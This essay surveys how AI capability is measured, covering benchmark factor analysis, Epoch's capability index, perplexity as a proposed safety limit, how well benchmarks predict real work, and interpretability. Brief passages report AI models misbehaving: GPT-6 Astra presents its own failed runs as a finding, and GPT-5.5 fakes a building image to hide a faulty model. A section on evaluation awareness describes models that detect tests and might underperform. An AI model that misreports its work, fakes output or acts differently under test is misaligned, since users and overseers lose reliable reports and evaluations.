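maths loading × knowledge loading = 0.8

maths loading × coding loading = 0.8

knowledge loading × coding loading = 0.7

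These equations give

(maths loading)² = (0.8 × 0.8) ÷ 0.7 ≈ 0.91

so the maths loading is about 0.96, and the same method gives about 0.84 for knowledge and for coding. A squared loading is the share of a test's variation that goes with the factor. Here that is 91% for maths and 70% each for knowledge and coding, or 77% on average. Somebody who replaced the table with one number per model would therefore lose less than a quarter of the variation in it.

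One factor can fit most sets of correlations among three tests, because it has three loadings to adjust and three correlations to match. But ten tests have 45 correlations and only ten loadings, so one factor may well fail to reproduce them. If it does, researchers add factors until the remaining correlations are no bigger than chance would produce.

Published percentages are not always comparable. Some researchers report a factor's share of all the variation, like the 77% above. Others report its share of the variation that the tests have in common, which excludes variation specific to each test. In the invented example, that share would be 100%, because there is only one factor.

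### What researchers find in language models

The largest analysis of this kind is *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025), an Oxford master's thesis that appeared online in February 2026. It uses results for 4,395 open models and reviews earlier studies by Burnell et al. (2023), Ilić and Gignac (2024), and Ruan et al. (2024).

| Study | Models | Share explained by the largest factor |
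|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 33% of shared variation |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 66% of all variation |
| Ruan and colleagues | 77 | about 80% of all variation |
| Kearns, standard method | 4,395 | 72% of shared variation |
| Kearns, revised method | 4,395 | 41% of shared variation |

Ruan and colleagues' figure is high partly because their method treats all variation as shared, including the effects of quirks such as an awkward answer format. Ilić and Gignac first tried to group their tests by the human abilities in the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which Freiesleben suggests as a starting point. They couldn't get an acceptable fit, so they settled on a general factor plus a narrower one for reading, writing and specialist knowledge.

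Kearns used 19 sets of multiple-choice puzzles from the benchmark BIG-Bench Hard, with puzzles ranging from counting objects to detecting sarcasm. Models that did well on one set usually did well on the others. The average correlation between sets was 0.64, though it was as low as 0.11 between a set about sports and one about working out who is lying. Kearns extracted five factors. With the standard method, 15 of the 19 sets loaded most strongly on the same factor, which explained 72% of the shared variation.

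The revised method changed two assumptions. The standard method treats scores as rising in a straight line with ability, but a model that guesses on four-option questions still gets 25%, and no model can get more than 100%. Kearns therefore used an S-shaped curve that starts at the guessing rate. The revised method also let each model's size (its number of parameters) influence its abilities. With these changes, three large factors replaced the dominant one, explaining 41%, 36% and 14% of the shared variation. The 41% factor mostly concerned counting and simple parsing, and models improved on it at the smallest sizes. The 36% factor had more to do with sarcasm and everyday causes. Only the largest models did well on the 14% factor, which involved keeping track of things over many steps.

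The percentages all come from older open models answering multiple-choice questions, so they may not hold for the leading models of 2026, which use tools and spend hours on a task. Ilić and Gignac removed near-duplicates, which reduced their sample from 3,862 models to 591, whereas Kearns left near-duplicates in.

### A factor without a general ability

Even a very strong factor doesn't prove that a general ability exists. In 1916 the psychologist Godfrey Thomson showed that correlations like Spearman's could arise without one, an idea now known as sampling theory. Suppose that a mind has 100 small, unrelated skills, and each test draws on 60 of them at random. Two tests will share about 36 skills, since 60% of 60 is 36. If every skill counts equally and a score simply adds them up, the correlation between two tests is

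36 ÷ 60 = 0.6

Analyzing many such tests would produce one factor with loadings of about √0.6 ≈ 0.77, which would explain 60% of the variation. But that factor would only be an average of 100 separate skills.

Language models may well work like this, because almost every benchmark question requires a model to read instructions, recall facts and put the answer in the right form. Desai and colleagues found that a shared answer format predicted agreement between benchmarks better than a shared subject did, as Thomson would expect if handling a format is one of the skills. Someone choosing a model needn't care whether a score reflects one ability or many, since an average of many skills is still a useful summary. The question matters much more to someone like Borsboom, who wants a test score to be caused by a real attribute.

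Another worry is that the general factor measures resources, because larger models with more training do better at nearly everything. Kearns argues that Ilić and Gignac's factor is "best explained as a proxy for model scale". The same worry applies to Desai and colleagues' results.

Kearns's figures don't support such a strong conclusion. With the S-shaped curve but no information about size, the three largest factors already explained 41%, 37% and 14%. Adding size hardly changed the split, so the curve broke up the dominant factor. Kearns also let the factors correlate, and all three large ones rise with size, so there could still be a general factor above them, as in the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory.

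Model size does, however, account for about 47% of the variation in Kearns's dominant factor. When Kearns removed the effect of size from every score, the average correlation fell from 0.64 to 0.48, which is still substantial. Some of the remaining correlation could reflect other resources, because a small model trained on a great deal of text may have cost more than a larger one.

But if more training gives a model a general ability, as years of schooling make people better at many things, then the factor measures both resources and ability. The objection is stronger against treating the factor as evidence about how models think, because a pattern that comes from comparing cheap models with expensive ones may disappear among models that cost the same.

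### Different tests on one scale

Factor analysis works best with a full table of scores, but most models have scores on only some of the tests. Schools have a similar problem when pupils sit different exam papers, and they solve it with item response theory, which estimates pupils' ability and the questions' difficulty together. The research group Epoch AI applies the same method to whole benchmarks instead of single questions. Its Capabilities Index combines 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*.

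The formula, from Epoch AI's *Methodology*, is the one that Desai and colleagues used for single questions with a slope added:

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

*C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty and α is the slope, which controls how sharply the benchmark separates models. When *C* equals *D*, the expected score is 50%. ARC-AGI-1 and WeirdML, a test of machine-learning programming, both have a difficulty of 145.4, but their slopes are 0.21 and 0.08. As a model's capability rises from 140 to 150, its expected score rises from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI-1 but only from 39% to 59% on WeirdML. ARC-AGI-1 is therefore better at separating models near its difficulty, while WeirdML is useful over a wider range of capabilities.

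An invented example shows how this links models that never took the same test. Let both benchmarks have a slope of 0.1.

| Model | Old test (difficulty 130) | New test (difficulty 160) | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| F | 50% | – | 130 |
| G | 88% | 27% | 150 |
| H | – | 73% | 170 |

F took only the old test and H took only the new one, but G took both. G is 20 points ahead of F on the old test, and H is 20 points ahead of G on the new test, so H is 40 points ahead of F. Epoch AI estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes at once by finding the values that best fit the known scores.

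The scale of the scores is arbitrary. Epoch AI fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, much as Celsius fixes the freezing and boiling points of water at 0 and 100, so a model at 150 isn't 15% more capable than one at 130. Epoch AI also gives a range of plausible values for each model's score. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) describes a change of statistical method that makes these ranges better justified.

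The index can't show that there is one general ability, because Epoch AI assumed as much when it gave each model one number. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, who developed the method, say openly that one number can't fully capture a model's abilities and that they chose it for simplicity. They had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, so about four fifths of the table was empty:

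1,324 ÷ (179 × 38) ≈ 19% filled

On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the single number still explained 81% of the variation on average, but it didn't capture some differences between model families. Claude models did better than it predicted on a coding test and worse on GeoBench, a test that involves images, while Gemini models did better than predicted on GeoBench. Ho and colleagues take this as weak evidence that Anthropic and Google were training for different strengths.

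### A profile instead of a number

One way to keep those differences is to give each model several scores. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026), from the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, scores models on four skills: fluid intelligence (mostly abstract puzzles), scientific knowledge and reasoning, agentic capabilities (long practical tasks), and performance on older question-answering tests. The lab chose these names after looking at which benchmarks depended on each skill. The same analysis includes groups of people, from average adults to committees of experts.

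Comparing people with models makes a single scale of ability hard to defend. Most people do very well on the ARC-AGI puzzles and about as well as chance on GPQA's graduate science questions, while many models do the opposite. No single ordering of the tests by difficulty can be right for both people and models.

The four-skill version predicted held-out scores much better than the one-number version, with a gain of about 1,000 ± 33 on the study's measure of predictive accuracy. Only about 107 of that gain came from added assumptions, such as that experts are at least as good as average adults at everything. The result is strong evidence for a profile of skills over a single number when people and machines are on the same scale. It is weaker evidence about machines alone, because some of the gain must come from including people. The data were also sparse, with only 6% of the table filled,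 and four of the ten runs placed the human groups differently.

By late August 2026, the best models outperformed every human group in scientific knowledge and reasoning, but on puzzles they probably outperformed only the average adult. GPT-6 Astra came out in September, so the puzzle results may already be out of date.

The best-known profile starts with a theory instead of scores. It comes from *A Definition of AGI*, which Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, and a large group of colleagues published in October 2025. They define AGI as an AI that matches the range and skill of a well-educated adult's thinking. They took ten abilities from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, adapted tests for each, and made each ability worth 10% of the total score.

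| Ability (each out of 10%) | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

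The scores for each ability are more useful than the totals. GPT-5 got full marks in mathematics but zero for storing new memories from one session to the next, a gap that its overall score of 150 on Epoch AI's scale doesn't show. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a system could score 90% overall and still be severely limited by a kind of amnesia. GPT-5 is well over a year old, so its scores are weak evidence about current models.

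One objection to the list is that it is based on people. Kearns thinks it is a mistake to apply a whole theory of human abilities to language models, which are a different kind of system. Ilić and Gignac could not make their tests fit the human categories, which supports this view. Some of the ten abilities also mean something different in a machine. A model's speed depends on the chips it runs on, and its developer can add a store of memories without retraining it. A list based on people could leave out abilities that only machines have.

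Hendrycks and colleagues ask whether an AI matches an educated adult, and for that purpose the list of abilities should come from adults. But that is no reason to believe that machine abilities divide into the same ten parts, or that speed should count for as much as mathematics.

### Perplexity as a yardstick

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has suggested a single number that doesn't come from tasks at all. Developers first train a language model to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge amount of text, a stage called pretraining. They then train it further to reason, write software and follow instructions. Perplexity measures how well the pretrained model predicts text it hasn't seen:

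perplexity = e^(average of −ln *p*)

where *p* is the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next. If a model gives every actual next word a probability of one quarter, then −ln ¼ = ln 4 ≈ 1.386 every time, the average is the same, and

perplexity = e^(ln 4) = 4

The model's uncertainty is equivalent to a choice among four equally likely words. A model that predicted every word with certainty would have a perplexity of 1.

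In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki asks developers to agree on limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and to cross each limit only after they get better at understanding and monitoring their models. He made the proposal on 22 November 2026, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026), and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called it the most important thing the company had published in a while.

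OpenAI reports the logarithm of perplexity on its own private code. It was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for the model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. If these are natural logarithms, the geometric average probability of the correct token rose only from 37% for GPT-3.5 to 47% for the latest of the three models.

Perplexity has an advantage over an index of benchmarks because nobody has to choose the tasks and leading models don't saturate it every year or two. Someone still has to choose the text, however, and Pachocki concedes that code is a poor test of GPT-2 and GPT-3, given what they were trained on. He also admits that different developers' figures are hard to compare, that nobody knows the lowest possible value, and that reasoning at length makes a model much more capable without lowering its perplexity. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to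 Set AI Safety Limits* reports that, according to Google DeepMind researchers, a low score doesn't prove accuracy.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomes the figures and calls pretraining loss, which is the logarithm of perplexity, an excellent research tool. He objects to using it for limits because it ignores everything a model gains from reinforcement learning, the later stage in which developers reward good results. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* gives his comparison of OpenAI's losses with scores on Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's index:

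| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 predict text almost equally well but are 22 points apart on the index. A limit of 0.89 on prediction loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the more capable model. Three versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet also had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140. The blogger thezvi notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's graph shows little change from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2, almost three years later.

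Kaplan is right that perplexity can't be the single measure of intelligence. The capability index he relies on has faults, but a 22-point gap is too large for them to explain. Joseph Chen's *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) gives a reason to expect such gaps. It reviews six definitions of intelligence and finds that prediction explains a great deal, but not how a system turns good predictions into useful behaviour. Chen therefore proposes also counting the ability to benefit from predictions. On that account, o3 was no better than GPT-4o at predicting but much better at using its predictions.

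### What would favour one number

The fairest way to compare one number with a profile is to hide some scores and see which predicts them better. The models should have had similar amounts of training, so that differences in the amount can't produce a general factor by themselves. The tests should include images, long practical tasks and problems written after the models came out. If the profile's extra numbers hardly improved the predictions, one number would be enough.

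The existing results support different conclusions because they cover different subjects and tasks. Desai and colleagues found that treating reasoning and knowledge as separate abilities barely helped to predict models' answers, which supports using one number for AI systems on written tests. The four-skill index supports using a profile of separate scores once people, puzzles and practical work are included. A single number therefore seems reasonable for a rough ranking of language models, but not for deciding whether a model has reached human level.

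Good predictions still wouldn't show whether the number measures one ability or, as Thomson argued, an average of many skills. Developers could find out more by training a model on one kind of task, such as geometry, and retesting it on all the tests. If geometry practice raised a single general ability, scores should rise on every test in proportion to that test's loading on the general factor. If Thomson was right, scores should rise only on tests that share skills with geometry, and scores on a test of sarcasm should hardly change.

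## Do benchmark scores predict performance on other tasks?

People usually look up a model's scores on public tests to predict how well it will do their own work, which no test contains. Researchers can check such a prediction without agreeing on what intelligence is. They write down the prediction, give the model the new tasks, and compare its performance with what they predicted.

A forecast might be about which of two models will do better, what share of new tasks a model will complete, or which particular tasks it will fail. Benchmarks could be good at predicting one of these and bad at another. They also have to predict better than release dates alone. Epoch AI calculates that the top score on its Capabilities Index has risen by about 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, so somebody who knew only the release dates could guess a lot about which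 models are better. A forecast also has to specify the harness, which made a large difference to GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3.

### Two tied models at work

Epoch AI tested six models on 11 tasks from its own staff's jobs, ranging from designing graphics to drafting short research articles, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. The project expanded on *How close is AI to taking my job*, in which the researcher Anson Ho tried to hand his work over to AI agents.

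In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) list the requirements an employee's work would have to meet on each task, and score a model by the share it meets. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led in October with an average of 65%. That is still a fail, because somebody has to find and fix the mistakes. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment on other AI models but set their text limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models. Fable 5.1 had plenty of examples of Epoch's graphic style but still produced a chart too cluttered to read easily.

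In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported on six newer models, none of which met the employee standard. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 17 points higher. Yet the two models have the same score on Epoch's index, as the blogger Zvi points out in *AI #195*. Anyone who relied on the index would have expected them to do about equally well.

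A tie on the index is only approximate, though. For earlier leading models, the 90% intervals were about three to five points wide, which is roughly three or four months of progress at the current rate. The work tasks are also few. If the gap between two models typically varied by 25 points from task to task, the standard error over 11 tasks would be

25 ÷ √11 ≈ 7.5 points

and the margin of error on a 17-point gap would be about 15 points either way. The gap is probably real, but its size is very uncertain.

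In October, GPT-6 Astra scored slightly higher than Fable 5.1 on the index but only matched it on Epoch's tasks, so in both rounds OpenAI's model did worse on those tasks than its index score suggested. Zvi's *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* describes mostly negative reports from users, who found that GPT-6.2 Astra could solve extremely hard problems but often misjudged what they wanted. Users who complain online aren't a random sample, but a test with fully specified questions would miss this weakness.

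Epoch's method also makes the models look a little worse than they are. Hong and colleagues removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. If testers keep dropping the tasks that models master, the models will always seem to fail at real work.

The Remote Labor Index has a larger sample, with 240 freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. Human judges compare each result with a professional's and decide whether a paying client would accept it. When the index launched, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. About eight months later, in mid-2026, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported success rates of 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5. Fable 5 could answer more than half the questions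 on Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) but completed fewer than one in six of the freelance projects, a rate that nobody could have worked out from its HLE score.

Release dates were a poor predictor here too. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* notes that Gemini 3 Pro scored only 1.25%, behind much older systems. The Center for AI Safety gave the three newest models a stronger harness, which may explain part of the difference. The Center also tried replacing its human judges with AI. The AI judges ranked the models correctly but gave GPT-5.5 almost three times the score it deserved. For example, they missed that GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake an attractive picture of a building whose 3D model was faulty.

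### Easy questions, asked repeatedly

A person who can do graduate mathematics can almost certainly count coffee mugs, but it is less safe to assume that an AI that passes a hard exam also has simpler skills. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tests this assumption with 544 easy questions. One asks how many of the mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

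*Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026) describes an exam with 136 families of four questions. Each family has an original question and three variations that change the wording, objects or layout. The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. When Kelly and colleagues required models to be right consistently across repeated tries and the variations in a family, the average for these five fell to 85.8%. The best, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 92.4%.

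This sounds like a hidden weakness, but most of the fall is arithmetic. A model that is right 97% of the time, with its mistakes scattered at random, would get four answers in a row right

0.97⁴ ≈ 89%

of the time, and 16 in a row (four tries at each of four questions) only 61% of the time. The observed 86% is close to the first figure and far above the second. Somebody who knew the single-try scores could therefore have predicted roughly this much inconsistency. The mistake would be to read 97% as "reliable". If a job had 50 simple steps, and a model did each one correctly 98% of the time and never noticed its errors, it would finish the whole job correctly only

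0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 36%

of the time.

Kelly and colleagues included an original question only if at least one of five earlier models failed it at least once in four tries and reviewers found the failure absurd, so error rates on ordinary easy questions are probably lower. Of the wrong answers, 73% involved visual perception, where longer reasoning helped much less than it did with text. The overall score would therefore mislead a company that only needs a model to read contracts.

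GPT-6.2 Astra came first on this exam but was well behind Fable 5.2 at Epoch's work, so consistency on short, clear questions evidently doesn't guarantee good judgement on long, vague ones.

### New puzzles of an old kind

Scores on one test should most easily predict scores on another test of the same kind. Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) tried this in *ConceptARC at Scale* with ConceptARC, a set of 160 coloured-grid puzzles like those in ARC-AGI-1. Each puzzle involves one of 16 concepts, such as counting or inside versus outside. The puzzles have been public since 2023, so recent models may have trained on them. Mondorf and colleagues wrote a program that generates new puzzles from the same concepts, and kept 1,600 after checking them by hand.

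Eight open models averaged 54.4% on the old puzzles and 31.2% on the new ones. Mondorf and colleagues reviewed the puzzles and judged the new ones no harder than the old ones, and perhaps easier, so they suspect that some of the models had been trained on the old ones.

The results look much more predictable in log odds, the scale that Hu and Frank used to compare easy and demanding versions of a task. On that scale, all eight models fell by a similar amount, between 1.0 and 1.6. The last column of the table gives a prediction for each model, made by applying the average fall of the other seven.

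| Model | Old puzzles | New puzzles | Forecast from the other seven |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 86.7% | 63.5% | 64.1% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 79.0% | 58.0% | 49.7% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 74.9% | 45.4% | 44.8% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 70.6% | 32.9% | 40.6% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 62.0% | 28.1% | 31.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 25.6% | 10.5% | 8.3% |
| Phi-4 Reasoning Plus | 22.6% | 7.1% | 7.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 13.9% | 4.0% | 4.2% |

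The worst forecast is off by about 8 points, and the models rank in the same order on both sets. Hardt likewise found that rankings hold across tests even when scores don't. In both cases, the wide spread between models helped keep the order the same. The old scores alone would have predicted the new ones badly, but adding a small trial of the new puzzles would have made the predictions quite accurate.

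An even fall in scores across models also casts some doubt on contamination as the main explanation, because the models come from four developers and contamination should have helped some more than others. The new puzzles may instead be harder for models. Qwen3.5-27B's score on counting fell from 91% to 33%, and Mondorf and colleagues mention that the old puzzles mostly show a count as separate bars, whereas the new ones lay coloured bars or stripes over the original grid. Testing people on both sets would help show whether the new puzzles are harder, but nobody has done this.

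Each new puzzle also has ten test grids, while the old ones have three. Qwen3.5-27B solved at least one grid in 93% of the puzzles but all ten in only 23%, so a single correct grid is weak evidence that a model has understood the rule.

The coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified shows that a popular test can lose most of its predictive value. It gives a model real bug reports from open-source projects and runs automatic tests on the model's repairs. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026) recounts that OpenAI said in February 2026 that the benchmark had lost its value. Models had seen some of the problems in training, and many of the automatic tests that OpenAI audited rejected correct repairs.

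These two faults make each other worse. If a test accepts only repairs that closely resemble the original programmer's, a model that remembers the original will pass, while one that works out a different correct repair will fail. Near the top of the leaderboard, a higher score might then reflect a better memory for old repairs, which is little help with a new bug. Faults like these seem to be common. Mantell and Stewart report that when Epoch AI reviewed eight more benchmarks in October, it verified one, found three flawed and lacked the information to judge the other four.

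### Predicting one question at a time

A buyer may also want to know which tasks a model will fail. ADeLe (AI evaluation with Demand Levels), which Lexin Zhou and a large group of colleagues published in *Nature* in 2026, is the most developed attempt to predict this. It works in five steps:

1. Experts write a scoring guide for each of 18 demands that a question can make, including reasoning, attention, knowledge of various sciences, and volume (roughly, how long the task would take a person).
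2. A language model uses the guides to rate every question, so that each question has 18 numbers. The ratings don't depend on which models get the question right.
3. The model under test answers thousands of rated questions. For each demand, the researchers plot its success rate against the level of the demand.
4. These curves give the model's ability profile. Its ability on a scale is the level of demand at which it succeeds about half the time.
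5. A statistical model learns from these results how demands and success are related. Given the ratings of a new question, it returns a probability that the model under test will answer correctly.

In an invented example with three of the scales, the last step could subtract each demand from the model's ability on that scale, multiply each difference by a weight learned from past results, and add the three products to get the log odds of success.

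| Scale | Ability | Demand | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 4.0 | 3.0 | 0.8 | +0.8 |
| Scientific knowledge | 3.5 | 4.0 | 1.0 | −0.5 |
| Volume | 3.0 | 5.0 | 0.6 | −1.2 |

The total is −0.9, so

probability of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^0.9) ≈ 29%

If someone shortens the task so that the demand for volume falls from 5 to 2, while the demands for reasoning and science stay the same, the contribution of volume becomes +0.6, the total becomes +0.9, and the forecast rises to 71%. A forecast based on the model's average benchmark score would have been the same for both versions.

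The ADeLe Team tested the real method on 15 models and scored its forecasts by AUC, the measure that Desai and colleagues used. Random guessing would score 0.5. For new questions from tasks already in the training data, the AUC averaged 0.82 and ranged from 0.775 to 0.882 across models. For questions from tasks that the predictor had never seen, it averaged 0.80 and ranged from 0.732 to 0.851. The forecasts were therefore almost as good for unfamiliar tasks, which is the best evidence that test results carry over to tasks nobody has yet given a model.

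The evidence has limits. AUC measures only whether the forecasts are in the right order, so a predictor could score well and still greatly overestimate the chance of success on every question. Some questions are hard for all models, and a forecaster who knew only which ones would also score above chance. None of the 15 models is newer than early 2025, and the ADeLe Team notes that much more powerful models and agents have appeared since. The unfamiliar tasks were still test questions with checkable answers, and nobody has shown that the 18 ratings would have predicted GPT-6.2 Astra's trouble working out what its users want.

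ADeLe helps explain why other forecasts fail. The ADeLe Team compared the abilities that 14 benchmarks were supposed to measure with the abilities that their questions actually tested. The best match was 40%, and nine of the 14 scored 0%, including sets based on the SAT and the LSAT (the American tests for college and law school admission). A forecast based on a benchmark's name therefore starts with the wrong information. They also object to indexes that give each model one number, and the tie between Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra may show why.

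### When a model suspects a test

All these forecasts depend on a model behaving the same way in use as it does in tests. Drivers slow down near speed cameras, so the cameras' records are a poor guide to how fast people drive elsewhere. Similarly, if a model can distinguish tests from ordinary use, its test results show only how it behaves when it detects a test.

Recent models often suspect that they are being tested. In a UK government test, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation (a test of whether it behaves as its developers intend) in 96% of cases, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026). A model won't necessarily act on this suspicion, and the figure comes from tests of conduct, not ability.

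Signs that it is being tested could make a model more careful than usual or lead it to perform below its ability, but they can't help it prove a theorem that is beyond it. A high score is still good evidence of what a model *can* do, but weaker evidence of what it *will* do for an ordinary user. Scores for honesty or harmlessness are affected most, since those tests are entirely about what a model will do.

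### How far Mitchell is right

Melanie Mitchell thinks benchmark scores rarely predict real ability, and she is mostly right about success rates on open-ended work. No one could have predicted from HLE scores that Fable 5 would complete about a sixth of freelance projects, and the models at the top of Epoch's index still fell short of Epoch's standard for its staff. Research & Development World describes a similar result from AI agents that had six days and $3,000 each to do their own research. They produced complete papers but kept pursuing weak hypotheses, and reviewers rejected the papers.

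The other kinds of forecast succeed more often. The eight models in Mondorf and colleagues' study kept their order on new puzzles, and ADeLe's forecasts were nearly as good on unfamiliar tasks as on familiar ones. The exceptions mostly involve closely matched models, such as the two that tied on Epoch's index, or Claude Opus 5, which led on ARC-AGI-3 but only tied on the private puzzles of Witness. Benchmarks predict fairly well which of two very different models is better, but they are a bad guide to whether that model is good enough for a particular job.

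Most of this evidence comes from researchers who already had the results when they tested whether those results could have been predicted. A better study would publish its forecasts first. Researchers would forecast the success of each of about 20 current models from several companies in three ways: from its release date alone, from a single index, and from a profile like ADeLe's. Employers in different fields would then supply 400 tasks drawn at random from their staff's recent work, so that nobody could pick tasks to make the models look good or bad. Every model would get the same tools, and professionals would grade the results without knowing whether a model or a person produced them.

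The researchers could then compare the forecasts by their Brier score:

Brier score = average of (forecast probability − outcome)²

where the outcome is 1 for success and 0 for failure. A forecast of 70% scores 0.09 if the model succeeds and 0.49 if it fails, so lower is better. With 400 tasks, the margin of error on the difference between two models would be at most about 7 points, and a gap of 17 points would stand out clearly. The study would be expensive, because people would have to mark 8,000 pieces of work and AI judges are still too generous to replace them. If the index and the profile did no better than the release dates, Mitchell would be right. If the profile did much better than both, buyers would have a good reason to ask for profiles instead of rankings.

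## Can a model's internal workings be read well enough to measure it?

Two models can get the same benchmark score by different methods and then perform very differently in practical use. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to identify those methods. They have a great advantage over people who study brains, because anyone with a copy of a neural network can read every number in it, change any of them and run it again. But it is hard to work out what billions of numbers do together.

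Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, say that researchers understand how a network makes decisions if they can use their knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, "even on arbitrary inputs", or to achieve another practical goal, such as controlling it. By this standard, researchers can test a claim about a mechanism, much as they can test a forecast from a benchmark score.

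### Finding a part and changing it

Researchers first break a network into candidate parts. Single artificial neurons are hard to use as parts because most respond to several unrelated things. Networks seem to represent far more features (such as "this text mentions a bridge") than they have neurons, by giving each feature its own pattern of activity across many neurons. To separate these overlapping patterns, researchers often train a sparse autoencoder, an extra network that reconstructs the activity of one layer using only a few active units out of a very large number. Each unit is then a candidate feature.

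The next step is to guess what a feature stands for and test the guess. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) describes how researchers did this with a feature in Claude 3 Sonnet that responded to pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge and to mentions of it in several languages. The feature reached its highest levels only when that bridge was present, so it probably didn't stand for bridges or landmarks in general. When the researchers set the feature to ten times its normal maximum and asked Claude about its physical form, Claude replied that it was the Golden Gate Bridge. Changing the feature would not have had this effect if it merely accompanied mentions of the bridge.

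Researchers can also start with a concept and search for it with a probe, a simple formula that they fit to labelled examples:

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b

Here the *x*s are the activity levels of the neurons in a layer, and the fitting process chooses the weights *w* and the constant *b*. A positive score means the concept is present. A probe only finds a correlation, since a layer may contain information that the model never uses, so researchers still have to change the pattern and see whether the output changes as they predicted. They should then predict what the model will do with new inputs, where a wrong explanation is most likely to fail.

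### Addition on a circle

The clearest success is a study of a very small network. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained the network on modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock. Their numbers ran from 0 to 112 and then started again at 0, so 55 + 71 gave 13 instead of 126. The training data contained 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs with their answers, but not the rule.

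Nanda and colleagues found that the network turned each number into an angle:

angle of *n* = 360° × *k* × *n* ÷ 113

where *k*, the frequency, is a whole number. Adding two numbers then means rotating by one angle and then by the other. The sum wraps around automatically, because a full turn leads back to the start. The network stored each angle as a sine and a cosine and combined them using two identities from school trigonometry:

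cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B

sin(A + B) = sin A cos B + cos A sin B

For each possible answer, it rotated back by that answer's angle and took the cosine of the remaining angle. The correct answer leaves an angle of zero, which gives the maximum cosine of 1.

A single circle would be unreliable because some wrong answers also come close to 1. The network used five circles and added up the results. The table shows this for 55 + 71 with all five circles weighted equally, although the real network weighted them somewhat differently.

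| Frequency *k* | Answer 13 (correct) | Answer 14 | Answer 21 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 1.00 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| 35 | 1.00 | −0.37 | −0.99 |
| 41 | 1.00 | −0.65 | 0.82 |
| 42 | 1.00 | −0.69 | 0.99 |
| 52 | 1.00 | −0.97 | −0.42 |
| **Total** | **5.00** | **−1.97** | **1.40** |

At frequency 14, the wrong answer 21 scores almost as high as the correct answer, 13, but at frequency 35 its score is close to the lowest possible.

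Neat patterns can be coincidences, so Nanda and colleagues tested their explanation by changing the network, and found strong evidence for it. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the network's output made its loss (the logarithm of perplexity) much worse, while removing everything except the five reduced the loss by 70%. When they blocked the ten signals that the output should depend on, a sine and a cosine for each frequency, the loss rose to 5.27, worse than the ln 113 ≈ 4.73 of a random guesser. Finally, they replaced 433 of the 512 neurons in the network's main processing layer with formulas based on their explanation. The loss rose by only 3%, and accuracy didn't change.

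### Memorising or calculating

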